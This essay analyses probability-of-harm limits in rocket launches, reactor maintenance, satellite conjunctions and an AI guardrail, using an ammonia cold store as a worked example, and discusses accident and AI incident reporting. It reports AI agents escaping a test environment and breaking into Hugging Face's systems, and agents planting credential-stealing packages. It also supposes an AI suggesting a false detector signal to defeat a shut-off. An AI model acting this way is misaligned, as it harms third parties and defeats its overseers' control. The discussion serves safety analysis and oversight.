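The analyst can leave the AI outside the system boundary only while the AI does nothing but answer. If the cold store let an AI agent operate the valves, the agent would be one of the components, and its failures would be hard to list in advance. Even an AI that only answers might suggest something that the tree doesn't contain, such as feeding the detector a false signal so that the shut-off can stay connected without tripping. The analyst would then need to add a branch, but could do so only after learning of the suggestion.

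## Stopping an action when the probability crosses a limit

Estimating the probability of harm protects the contractor only if too high an estimate triggers a response. Rocket operators, nuclear plant staff and satellite operators already calculate the probability of a defined event before they act, and they hold back or change their plans when it exceeds a limit.

| | Rocket launch (US) | Equipment out of service at a reactor (US) | Close approach between satellites (NASA) |
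|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The launch kills or seriously injures a member of the public | Core damage | Two objects in orbit collide |
| Main limit | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | A frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, and an added probability of 1 in 100,000 per job | About 1 in 2,300 per encounter |
| Who calculates | The launch operator, whose methods the FAA reviews | The plant's own staff | A NASA team |
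| Above the limit | The operator may not launch | Staff do not normally start the job | The team treats the encounter as high risk, and the operator may move the satellite |

### Expected casualties from a rocket launch

eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets the American launch limits, and FAA (2026) announced in March that the rules in Part 450 now cover all launch and reentry licensing. The limit on expected casualties covers debris, toxic gas, and blast waves that do damage far from the explosion. The FAA decides on other hazards case by case. People in aircraft have a separate limit, and the limit for workers at neighbouring launch sites is twice as high as the public's.

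Engineers calculate expected casualties by multiplying the probability of each failure by the number of people it would hurt, then adding up the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person therefore counts the same as a 1 in 10 million chance of hurting 1,000 people. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this kind of sum, and the launch rules partly address their objection with two more tests. No single member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The operator must also consider what would happen if the rocket did fail. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the operator must be able to end the flight safely or satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough. In a conference paper, the FAA presented such consequence tests as a replacement for the old requirement that every guided expendable rocket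 carry a highly reliable abort system.

Engineers don't have time to recalculate expected casualties while a rocket is climbing, so they convert the limits into flight boundaries before launch. The safety system must abort the flight if real-time data show that the rocket has crossed a boundary, or if the tracking data become invalid and continuing could take the rocket across one. The boundaries must avoid aborts that would put the public at more risk than letting the flight continue. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues' rule assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice.

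A limit on the risk of each launch doesn't cap the total risk per year, which grows with the number of launches. The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) reports 217 American commercial launches in 2025 and a government forecast of 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If every flight just met the limit, expected casualties would rise from about 0.02 a year to 1. The actual numbers are probably well below these, because many flights should be under the limit.

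The FAA's recent changes have not addressed this. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes three November proposals on when operators must abort and how they may account for a vehicle breaking up. Neither these nor the five October proposals appear to change the casualty limit. For aircraft, the FAA has loosened its limits. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026) reports that the agency has eliminated a "rolling limit" on this risk as launches become more frequent. A rolling limit normally caps the total risk over a moving period, which a per-launch limit can't do.

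### A ceiling and a budget for reactor maintenance

American reactor operators must assess the added risk before they take safety equipment out of service for maintenance. The industry's guideline for this, NUMARC 93-01, uses core damage as the event. The figures usually quoted from it combine a ceiling on the momentary risk with a budget for the risk that builds up during the job:

- Staff should think very carefully before choosing to enter a state in which the core damage frequency is above 1 in 1,000 per year.
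- They should not normally choose a job that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage.
- If the job adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, they should take extra precautions, such as postponing other work or protecting the pumps that still run.
- Below 1 in a million, ordinary controls are enough.

The added probability is:

*(frequency during the job − normal frequency) × length of the job*

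Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and removing a pump raises it to 1 in 10,000. The job passes the level for extra precautions after about four days and uses up the budget after about 41. If removing the pump raised the frequency to the ceiling instead, those times would be about nine hours and less than four days.

A budget alone would let staff put the plant in a state with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 per year for up to five minutes, since the added probability would still be just under 1 in a million. A ceiling prevents this, but without a budget staff could run the plant for months with a moderately raised risk.

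Both limits concern states that staff choose to enter. If a pump breaks, the plant is already in the riskier state, and staff have to decide how to get out of it. The contractor's situation has elements of both, because he chose to disconnect the shut-off but had already done so when he asked. The nuclear figures also leave room for judgement, whereas a guardrail withholds the answer automatically.

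### Collision probabilities in orbit

A satellite collision is easy to define. It happens if the centers of the two objects come closer than their combined radius. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains how analysts estimate its probability. They estimate both orbits from tracking data, describe the likely errors with a bell curve, and calculate how much of that curve falls inside the collision distance.

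The NASA team that assessed collision risk for the agency's robotic satellites monitored every encounter with a collision probability above 1 in 10 million, according to Balch and colleagues, and treated those above 0.00044 (about 1 in 2,300) as high risk. These figures are several years old. When an encounter is days away, operators can wait for better tracking data even if the probability has passed a threshold, and the new data usually shows whether they need to move the satellite.

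### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested an early version of the AI guardrail in their 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles. They used a "bandit", a standard learning problem named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There were ten actions, each with ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden rule determined which features earned a reward, and the reward also varied at random. The program first treated every possible rule as equally likely, then learned from the rewards it received.

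In this version, the bandit exploded and the episode ended if a single payout went above a set level. Bengio and colleagues set that level at roughly the average payout they expected from the best action, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

Before each step, a guardrail rejected any action whose estimated probability of explosion was above a rejection threshold. If it rejected all ten, the episode ended. The guardrails estimated the probability in different ways:

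| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The probability under the true hidden rule, which no real guardrail would know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| An average over all rules, weighted by how plausible each is | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally lower rewards than with the true rule |
| The highest probability under any rule that is plausible enough | Few deaths and little reward if many rules count as plausible enough, and frequent deaths if few do |
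| The probability under the rule with the highest plausibility × probability of harm | Very cautious, with results like those of the highest-probability guardrail when it counts many rules |

The first row shows that better prediction wouldn't have been enough. If every action had a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent. To keep the chance of death in an episode to 10 percent, the threshold for each action would have to be about 1 in 240.

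The third guardrail also had a fault that was not visible in its overall results. Bengio and colleagues counted how often its estimate was at least as high as the true probability, and this happened more often than their theory guaranteed. But when few rules counted as plausible enough, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of explosion was one half. The good overall result came from the less dangerous actions, so a developer who checked only that result would have missed the guardrail's worst errors.

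The experiment is small, and it is easier than the cold store because the program could see every explosion and the true rule was always among the candidates. The experiment shows how the choice of estimate trades deaths against rewards, but not how large either would be for real questions.

### A limit on each answer and a limit on the deployment

The 2026 guardrail limits the rise in the log-odds of H that releasing an answer causes. With *p* as the probability of H, the calculation is:

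*rise = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] with the answer − ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] without it*

The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise is α or more, where α is a number the designer chooses. A fall in risk counts as a rise of zero. When both probabilities are small, the rise is close to the natural logarithm of their ratio, so an α of 0.69 stops answers that at least double the risk, and an α of 2.3 stops those that multiply it by ten or more. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a value.

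Bengio and colleagues also define a limit for the whole deployment, A_safe. It caps how much the log-odds of H can rise when the system runs with its guardrail, compared with a system that never answers. The guardrail doesn't check this limit while running, so the designer has to show, or assume, that a system in which each answer meets the limit α will also stay within A_safe. They acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total. They suggest dividing A_safe among a limited number of answers, or keeping a running total of how much of it the answers have used. They leave the details for later work, including whether to ever reset that total to zero.

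The two AI limits resemble the nuclear ceiling and budget, but both depend on ratios, while the nuclear budget adds up probabilities. This causes trouble when H covers many people. Suppose contractors at 1,000 cold stores ask the question from the worked example, and each reconnects the shut-off unless the AI says it may stay disconnected. As in that example, each store has a 2 in a million chance of losing 10 tonnes of ammonia with the shut-off connected and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it disconnected.

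| What H covers | Rise from the first answer | Rise from all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A large release at the asking contractor's store | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| A large release at any of the 1,000 stores | 0.05 | 4.0 |

If H covers all the stores, the first answer raises the probability of H only from about 0.002 to 0.0021. A guardrail with α set at 0.5 would release that answer and every later one, and the probability would end up at about 0.095. If H covers only the store that asked, the same guardrail blocks all 1,000 answers. So the limit on each answer needs a local H, and the limit on the deployment needs an H that covers everybody. Bengio and colleagues use a single H for both.

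A nuclear-style budget would avoid the problem with ratios, because each answer adds about 1 in 10,000 to the probability wherever the store is. With a budget of 1 in 100, the guardrail would stop after about 100 answers. But it would then refuse the next contractor only because others had asked before him. A nuclear plant can postpone a job or put a pump back into service to stop the risk building up, but an AI provider can't control who asks, and it can't withdraw advice that a contractor has already followed.

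### The four harm events under the new rule

In the worked example, a fixed refusal limit of 1 in 100,000 led to different decisions depending on which of four harm events the designer put at the top of the fault tree. The table applies the 2026 rule to the same events, and the text below it explains the last column.

| Harm event | Shut-off connected | Shut-off disconnected | Rise in log-odds | Rise with a floor of 1 in 100,000 |
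|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Any leak | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 0 |
| B. At least 10 tonnes escape | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| C. Somebody receives a dangerous dose | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| D. Somebody dies | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 0 |

Disconnecting the shut-off multiplies the probability of B, C and D by 50. With any α below 3.9, the guardrail therefore refuses the action whichever of the three the designer chose as the harm event, which is an advantage over the fixed limit. The probability of event A still does not rise.

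That advantage shrinks because Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a small floor, ε, to the floor before they calculate. They do this because the log-odds of a probability of zero are infinite. They don't say how small the floor should be. The last column uses 1 in 100,000. Both probabilities of a death are below that, so the calculated rise is zero. With α at 2, the guardrail would refuse only under event B, and with α at 1, under B and C.

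The floor matters even if contractors often ignore the AI. If contractors leave the shut-off disconnected at the rates assumed earlier, with and without an answer, the rise is 0.45 for B and C, but the floor reduces it to zero for D.

Removing the floor would make the guardrail refuse some answers that carry almost no risk. If an answer raised the chance of a death from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10 billion, the rise would be 4.6, and the guardrail would refuse it. The floor prevents such refusals but brings back an absolute limit, so a designer should choose it as carefully as α and set a separate one for each harm event. A floor of 1 in 100,000 may be tolerable for a sore throat, but for an event as bad as an airliner crash, it would hide any increase that left the probability below 10,000 times aviation's limit of one in a billion.

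### When ignorance looks like safety

Satellite analysts have found that a collision probability can fall because their data got worse. They call this probability dilution. Take two satellites with a combined radius of 20 metres, and suppose that the best estimate puts them on an exact collision course. If the position error is the same in every direction, the probability of a collision is:

*1 − e^(−R² ÷ 2S²)*

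Here *R* is the combined radius and *S* is the typical size of the error in their relative position.

| Position error | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.86 |
| 100 m | 0.02 |
| 1 km | 0.0002 |
| 10 km | 0.000002 |

Raising the error from 100 metres to 1 kilometre moves the encounter from well above NASA's high-risk threshold to below it, although the satellites are in the same places and the best estimate still has them colliding. The probability falls because the bell curve spreads over a much larger area while the collision zone inside it stays the same size.

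Balch and colleagues show that a fixed threshold misses more collisions as the error grows. When the error is ten times the combined radius, the NASA threshold catches about 91 percent of real head-on collisions. At twenty times, it catches about 65 percent, and above roughly 34 times, it catches none. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, that limit is an error of about 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are usual. A lower threshold helps, but no single threshold catches the same share of collisions at every level of data quality.

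"Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem" traces misplaced confidence that satellites are safe to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one. When the data are poor, an analyst has little reason to believe either, but the calculation gives a near-certain probability of no collision. The paper then proves the false confidence theorem, which states that for nearly any spread of probability over an unknown quantity, there is some false statement to which the method will almost always give a high probability. The proof uses a tiny zone around the true value. The statement "the true value lies outside this zone" is false, but it gets a high probability because the zone is so small.

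A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, could reply that the calculation is sound. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the usual calculation amounts to a Bayesian one that starts by treating all positions as equally likely. If that starting point is right, only about two in a million encounters with an estimated miss of zero and an error of 10 kilometres would be collisions, so the low probability is a good forecast of how often they happen. Balch and colleagues ask instead how many of the real collisions the threshold would catch. An operator deciding how often to use fuel may care more about the forecast, but anyone relying on a warning system needs to know how many collisions it misses. Balch and colleagues accept that their theorem won't end the argument, and that analysts must check in each case whether it affects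 a statement anyone cares about.

### Narrow harm events and the cautious estimate

An AI's harm estimate can be diluted in the same way. Suppose the machinery room has 50 pipe joints and the predictor's input includes an inspection report saying that joint 14 is weak. If the contractor works beside joint 14 with the shut-off disconnected, the chance of a serious injury is 1 in 50. Beside any other joint, it is close to zero. He doesn't say which joint he is repairing, so the predictor averages over all of them and gets 1 in 2,500. With a refusal limit of 1 in 1,000, the guardrail releases the answer. It would have refused if he had mentioned joint 14.

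As with the satellites, the average is a fair forecast for all the contractors who send that message, but it does not protect the one at joint 14. The narrower the harm event, the worse this problem can get. If the event requires a particular person to be in a particular place at a particular moment, missing information spreads the probability over many other outcomes and leaves little on the event itself. Replacing one injury event with 50, one for each joint and each with its own limit, would make things worse, because every event could stay under its limit while their total exceeded the original one.

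Events defined as exceeding a threshold are less vulnerable to dilution, because uncertainty can raise their probability. Over 30 minutes, a dangerous dose of ammonia takes about 3,550 ppm. If the predictor's best estimate is 1,000 ppm and its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, the chance of exceeding that level is about 1 in 1,100. If they are typically off by a factor of five, the chance is about 1 in 5, so the guardrail is more likely to stop the action. Uncertainty lowers the probability only when the best estimate is already above the threshold, and even then the probability stays above one half. This is another reason to define H as "at least" a certain quantity or dose.

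The 2026 rule also partly resists dilution. Not knowing which joint is involved divides the probability of injury by 50 whether the system releases the answer or withholds it, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. But the division can push both probabilities below the floor, and then the rise disappears.

Another remedy is to replace the average with a cautious estimate, as two of the guardrails in the bandit experiment did. Suppose the guardrail treats each joint as a separate theory of where the contractor is working. The version that multiplies plausibility by harm picks joint 14 and uses its estimate of 1 in 50, so it refuses the contractor at joint 14 and also the contractors at the other 49 joints.

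The version that considers only theories that are plausible enough can fail here. It ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps one only if it has at least a set share of the combined plausibility of itself and every theory above it. If the 50 joints are equally plausible and the share is one tenth, it keeps ten of them, and joint 14 may not be among them. To keep all 50, the designer would have to set the share at one fiftieth or less, and a room with 200 joints would need one two-hundredth or less. Dilution can therefore affect the remedy too, because each possibility becomes less plausible as the predictor divides its uncertainty more finely.

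Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite that is very likely to contain it. The operator acts if the two regions overlap, and nobody has to calculate a collision probability. If each region has a 99.9 percent chance of containing its satellite, at most about 0.23 percent of encounters would end in an unexpected collision, even if every encounter were a real collision course. The guarantee depends on well-behaved tracking errors and on the operator moving the satellite whenever the regions overlap. Poor data make the regions larger, so they lead to more manoeuvres instead of fewer. Many of those manoeuvres would be unnecessary, and Balch and colleagues recommend gathering more data first when there is time.

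A guardrail could do the same by asking "Which joint are you working on?" before it decides. The contractor could answer in a few seconds, and the answer would change the estimate from 1 in 2,500 to either 1 in 50 or almost nothing. An AI that always asked for more information would be as useless as one that always refused, so the designer needs a rule for which facts to ask about. Under the launch rules, losing the tracking data leads to an abort only if flying on could cross a safety boundary. Similarly, the guardrail could ask only when at least one plausible answer would take the estimate over the refusal limit, and refuse if the contractor couldn't answer. The designer would still have to decide how plausible an answer must be to count, and the contractor could give the wrong joint number.

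## Checking afterwards whether the event happened

When the repair is over, somebody has to find out whether the harm event H happened. Otherwise the guardrail could put the chance of a serious injury at 1 in 2,000 for years, and nobody would know if that was ten times too low. A clear definition helps, but an auditor also needs some arrangements around it:

- A named body decides. For the cold store this could be the safety regulator, which has less at stake than the AI's developer or the owner of the building.
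- The evidence exists for other reasons. Hospitals keep notes and gas detectors store readings whether or not anyone is auditing an AI.
- The decision has a deadline. H covers deaths within 30 days, so the regulator might have to decide within two months.
- Somebody can correct a wrong decision, and the first decision stays on record.

### The EU's count of major accidents

EU law formally provides all of this for major accidents at chemical sites. An authority in each country decides whether an accident meets the Annex VI criteria and, if it does, has a year to report it to a database called eMARS. The European Environment Agency took over the database from the Commission's researchers in January 2026. Before a country can file new reports, it has to confirm that its old ones were transferred correctly. Countries can also draft changes to a published report while the published version stays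 available.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022, when about 11,000 sites came under the directive. It lists 87 events, of which 62 were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was something else. Its conclusion gives a rate of 22 major accidents a year, down from a long-run average of just under 30. But 62 accidents in four years is 15.5 a year. Dividing all 87 events by four gives about 22, so the Commission seems to have counted near misses as major accidents. The text also gives 40 deaths, while a chart of deaths by year adds up to 24, perhaps because the chart covers fewer events.

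The yearly figures are also incomplete for recent years. The recorded number of major accidents fell from 24 in 2021 to 6 in 2022, probably mostly because of reporting delays. The European Commission warns on the database's website that the last three years of statistics are unreliable, because a report takes about three years to go through investigation, review and translation, and legal action can delay it further. Maureen Wood, who studies accidents at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave an average of 33 major accidents a year for 2014 to 2018. Some of the fall since then comes from the departure of the United Kingdom, which had 8 percent of the sites. Some may also be a real decline, but too many reports are still missing to tell how much.

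The Commission nevertheless treats the low numbers of major accidents as evidence that the directive works. The *Seveso Monitoring Study interim report* (2018), by the Commission's consultants Wood Environment & Infrastructure Solutions, was more careful. Most of the officials and experts who answered its survey agreed that major accidents are too rare for their number to track risk.

Countries also differ in what they report, most clearly for near misses. The same consultants found that several officials thought reporting them was voluntary, and that the EU had no common method for identifying them. Some countries collect many more than they have to. Amec Foster Wheeler (2017) reported that Germany had created its own category for serious disturbances that had not yet led to an accident, and that the Netherlands was investigating about 30 incidents a year that fell below the Annex VI criteria.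 It was unclear whether either group was entered in the EU database. The Dutch figure for a single year is higher than the total number of near misses that all 27 countries reported in the four years to 2022. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that the number of reports in the database depends at least as much on countries' willingness to report as on the danger.

Records of ordinary work accidents show the same pattern. *Under reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2017), by EUROGIP, a French body that studies accident insurance, put the level of reporting at probably between 65 and 87 percent. The level differed notably between countries with a long history of compulsory accident insurance and those that had set up such schemes recently. A likely reason is that workers who expect compensation have a motive to report.

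Auditors can estimate what is missing. One method in EUROGIP's *Under reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2023) starts from deaths, which are hard to hide, and multiplies them by the usual number of non-fatal accidents per death. Another compares lists. *An Analysis of the Database Coverage of Industrial Accidents Involving Hazardous Materials* combined seven databases for 1984 to 1992 and found 535 separate accidents, 70 percent of them in only one database. One of its models resembles the way biologists estimate animal populations. In the simplest version:

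*estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both*

Suppose the sites' accident books record 40 ammonia injuries, hospitals record 30, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, 58 of which are on at least one list. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. If a hospital admission usually prompts the site to fill in its accident book, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

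### The wrong injuries at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack that opened straight into the air, and the vapour caught fire and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

In 2004 the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that the low rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety, meaning how well a plant keeps dangerous substances inside its equipment. An independent panel under the former secretary of state James Baker found the same mistake across BP's American refineries. Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and strained backs, which a firm can reduce with handrails and better boots without making a tower less likely to overflow.

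Anyone could audit the injury rate, but it measured the wrong event. Better evidence was available. The Safety Board found that vent stacks of this type at the refinery had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. Three major incidents in 2004 had also killed three people. After the explosion, the American Petroleum Institute published indicators that count equipment leaks and demands on safety systems separately from worker injuries.

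An auditor can use the cold store's minor grade of harm, sore throats, to check the estimate for deaths only if the same failures cause both. If most sore throats come from contractors who open a fitting without a mask, the number of sore throats could halve while the chance of a large leak doubled.

### Fukushima's three ratings

The International Nuclear Event Scale grades nuclear events from 0 to 7, and the country where the event happened assigns the grade. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5, the same as Three Mile Island, on 18 March and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April.

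Much of the radioactive material had already escaped by 18 March, so the rating of 5 was wrong when the Japanese regulator announced it. The head of the French regulator had publicly suggested a 6 three days earlier. By April the Japanese regulator had estimated the release at about 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent, and several tens of thousands of terabecquerels are enough for a 7. It had also stopped rating the reactors separately and now treated them as one event.

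The ratings were provisional, and the scale allowed the regulator to correct the 5, but for 25 days the public had a grade two steps too low, with no indication of how far it might move. An AI developer has another reason to track revisions. A predictor trained only on first verdicts will learn to underestimate the worst accidents, since those are the hardest to measure early. Each verdict in the training data should be dated and marked as provisional or final.

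### Staying just under a threshold

Firms have reasons to keep an injury or a quantity below the level at which the law applies, but the evidence that they do so is much stronger for injuries than for quantities.

In 2013 an American court sentenced Walter Cardin, a contractor's safety manager, to six and a half years in prison for hiding injuries at nuclear plants, including Browns Ferry. Prosecutors presented more than 80 injuries that he had left out or misclassified, including broken bones and torn ligaments. His employer had collected about $2.5 million in safety bonuses because its reported injury rates were low. One conviction can't show how common this is, but a 2009 survey by the US Government Accountability Office gives broader evidence. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners who responded said they had felt pressure to give workers insufficient treatment, which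 can keep an injury off the record because American rules exempt cases that need only first aid. Because the practitioners were describing their own experience, the survey is good evidence that the pressure is widespread, but only weak evidence of how many injuries went uncounted.

The evidence that owners limit their chemical stocks to avoid regulation is mostly indirect. American process-safety rules apply from 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of ammonia, and makers of refrigeration equipment advertise systems that need less as a way to stay below the limit. A smaller stock is also safer, so this is partly the intended effect of the law. Many sites just under a threshold would be a clearer sign of avoidance, but the EU's register lists only sites above the threshold. Amec Foster Wheeler reports that Finland inspects some sites from about a fifth of the EU's lower threshold, and that Hungary regulates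 sites with as little as one tonne of ammonia, so Hungarian law could cover the three-tonne cold store. These rules show that both governments consider such sites dangerous, but not that owners chose their stocks to escape the law.

A cold store owner who wanted to keep the recorded number of events low could send the contractor to a company clinic, which wouldn't assign the severity score that H depends on. An auditor should therefore prefer records made by people who don't benefit from a low count.

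### What the EU AI Act counts as a serious incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since adopted its own rules. Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

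- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Meeting one criterion is enough, as in Annex VI, but the criteria contain no numbers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of the terms as undefined or vague.

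Article 73 sets one of the two duties that use the definition. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure. Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died and two days if it seriously disrupted infrastructure. The deadline runs from when the provider knows of the incident and has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, and must then investigate. These rules deal with the problem of speed better than the EU's chemical database does.

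The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system. Its criteria for harm to property include how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. The Commission invited comments on the draft guidance and a draft reporting template until 7 November 2025. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* said the rules would apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably covers little until then.

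The other duty, in Article 55, applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, points out that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

If the contractor followed an AI's advice and ammonia put him in intensive care, the Act's wording "indirectly leads to" could well cover the injury. But the AI's provider is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable, and it would learn of the injury only if somebody connected it to the advice and told the provider. The Act has a deadline and a route for correction, but it relies on the provider to find the evidence.

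### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI reported this to the European Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines whether OpenAI was required to do so.

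Read literally, Article 3(49) probably did not cover the breach. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining category is damage to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

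The Commission has tried to fill the gap through its guidelines, which count a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed uses similar wording. The guidelines include the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so the institute argues that they cover breaches carried out by a model as well as attacks on one. This reading is sensible because the reporting duty exists to inform regulators about dangerous models. But neither document binds a court or a company, and a provider that did not want to report a breach could rely on the wording of the Act.

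A second uncertainty was whether the Act covered the model chiefly responsible for the breach. The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and this was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, also took part, and the institute considers that model the more natural ground for a report. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been more doubtful, although the harm to Hugging Face might have been the same.

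Two other cases suggest that companies do use the room the definition gives them, although legal doubt may not be the only reason.

| Incident in 2026 | What happened | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
| Australian government health portal, June | A breach of the portal | OpenAI has not said |
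| Hugging Face, July | Agents escaped a test and broke into the company's systems | Yes |

In separate recommendations for California, the Institute for Law & AI proposes making certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed. These include an autonomous cyberattack by a model, the copying of unreleased weights, and a model getting round its developer's controls. An auditor can look for each of these in logs. By contrast, California law sets a high threshold of harm for most reports, and one category depends on whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which no developer can judge with confidence. The institute would also let a state agency add categories without new legislation and require developers to keep evidence for five years.

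This is more promising than reinterpreting "serious harm to property" each time, but the category for evading controls needs a minimum threshold. Developers deliberately test whether models will evade their controls, and a minor evasion inside a sealed test could happen thousands of times. If developers reported every one, the regulator would find it hard to pick out the important ones. The Annex VI criteria use quantities to solve the same problem, and here the threshold could be whether the model reached a machine outside the test.

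### The harm that a refusal prevents

If the AI withholds its answer, nobody can observe what the contractor would have done with it, a difficulty that doesn't arise when checking whether a chemical accident happened.

Suppose 10,000 contractors ask about disconnected shut-offs and the guardrail refuses them all. The predictor estimated two injuries if the answers were released and one if they weren't. An auditor later finds one injury. That fits the estimates, but the auditor would also find one injury if the answers were harmless and the refusals prevented nothing. The auditor can test the predictor directly on answers that the system released, but these are the ones the predictor judged safe. The high estimates that cause refusals can't be tested this way.

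The standard remedy is an experiment. The system could release some answers at random when the estimate is close to the refusal limit, and the developer could compare what happens to people who got an answer and people who were refused. This might be acceptable for a sore throat, but nobody should do it where the answer may kill the asker or somebody else in the building. The experiment would also need too many people, because serious injuries are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 2 injuries in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 235,000 contractors in each group.

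An experiment that measures an earlier event in the chain needs far fewer contractors. In the worked example, 95 percent left the shut-off disconnected if the AI said they could, and 60 percent did if it refused. About 25 contractors in each group would normally be enough to detect that difference. The researcher would still need the fault tree to estimate injuries from the number of disconnected shut-offs, so any error in the tree would carry over into the estimate. But the experiment tests the number in the tree that depends on the AI, and ordinary accident records can test the others.

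A developer who rules out experiments can ask refrigeration engineers to review a random sample of the withheld drafts. The engineers can judge whether the advice was sound without releasing it, but not how contractors would have acted on it. They may also overlook the same things as the predictor.

### Learning from accidents that did not happen

Aviation has long had to learn from events that hurt nobody, because crashes are so rare. In its report on the EU's rules for reporting aviation occurrences, the European Commission explains that an accident often follows a chain of events, and that removing any link may prevent it. The rules require pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report listed types of event, generally within 72 hours. European authorities share these reports through a platform, described in EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting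 Systems (ECCAIRS) 2*, which ICAO makes available to other countries.

According to Wood and Fabbri (2019), it was also widely accepted in the chemical industry by the 1990s that data on accidents and near misses help to find weaknesses in how a plant controls its risks. But EU countries choose which chemical near misses to report, whereas the aviation rules list the reportable events and require witnesses to report them. The chemical database has 24 near misses for 62 major accidents, although near misses, such as a leak that somebody stops in time, should be much more common. In *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, Wood concludes that incident reports still give too little information about systemic and emerging risks.

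Since 1979, staff at the American nuclear regulator have calculated the chance that real events at reactors, such as a pump failing during a loss of power, would have led to core damage. They call an event a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million.

The same method would work for the cold store. Suppose a pipe leaks while the shut-off is disconnected and its alarm is silent, but a technician happens to notice and closes the line. The fault tree with the shared cable gives a 0.8 chance that nobody closes the line and a 0.3 chance that somebody then receives a dangerous dose, so the leak had a 0.24 chance of leading to H. An auditor can use such cases to check the tree's estimates before anyone is hurt. If ten such leaks occurred and none led to a dangerous dose, the probability of that result under the tree would be 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 percent, and the auditor should start to doubt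 the 0.8 or the 0.3.

AI developers already have some of the records this requires, and could obtain others.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld drafts, with the estimate and the refusal limit | Whether the guardrail followed its rule, and what it would have done under a revised H | No information about what happened at the site |
| Questions that a user rewords after a refusal | How often a refusal fails to stop the plan | An honest clarification looks much like an evasion |
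| Later messages in the same conversation, such as a report that an alarm is sounding | Precursors at the site | Few users come back to report |
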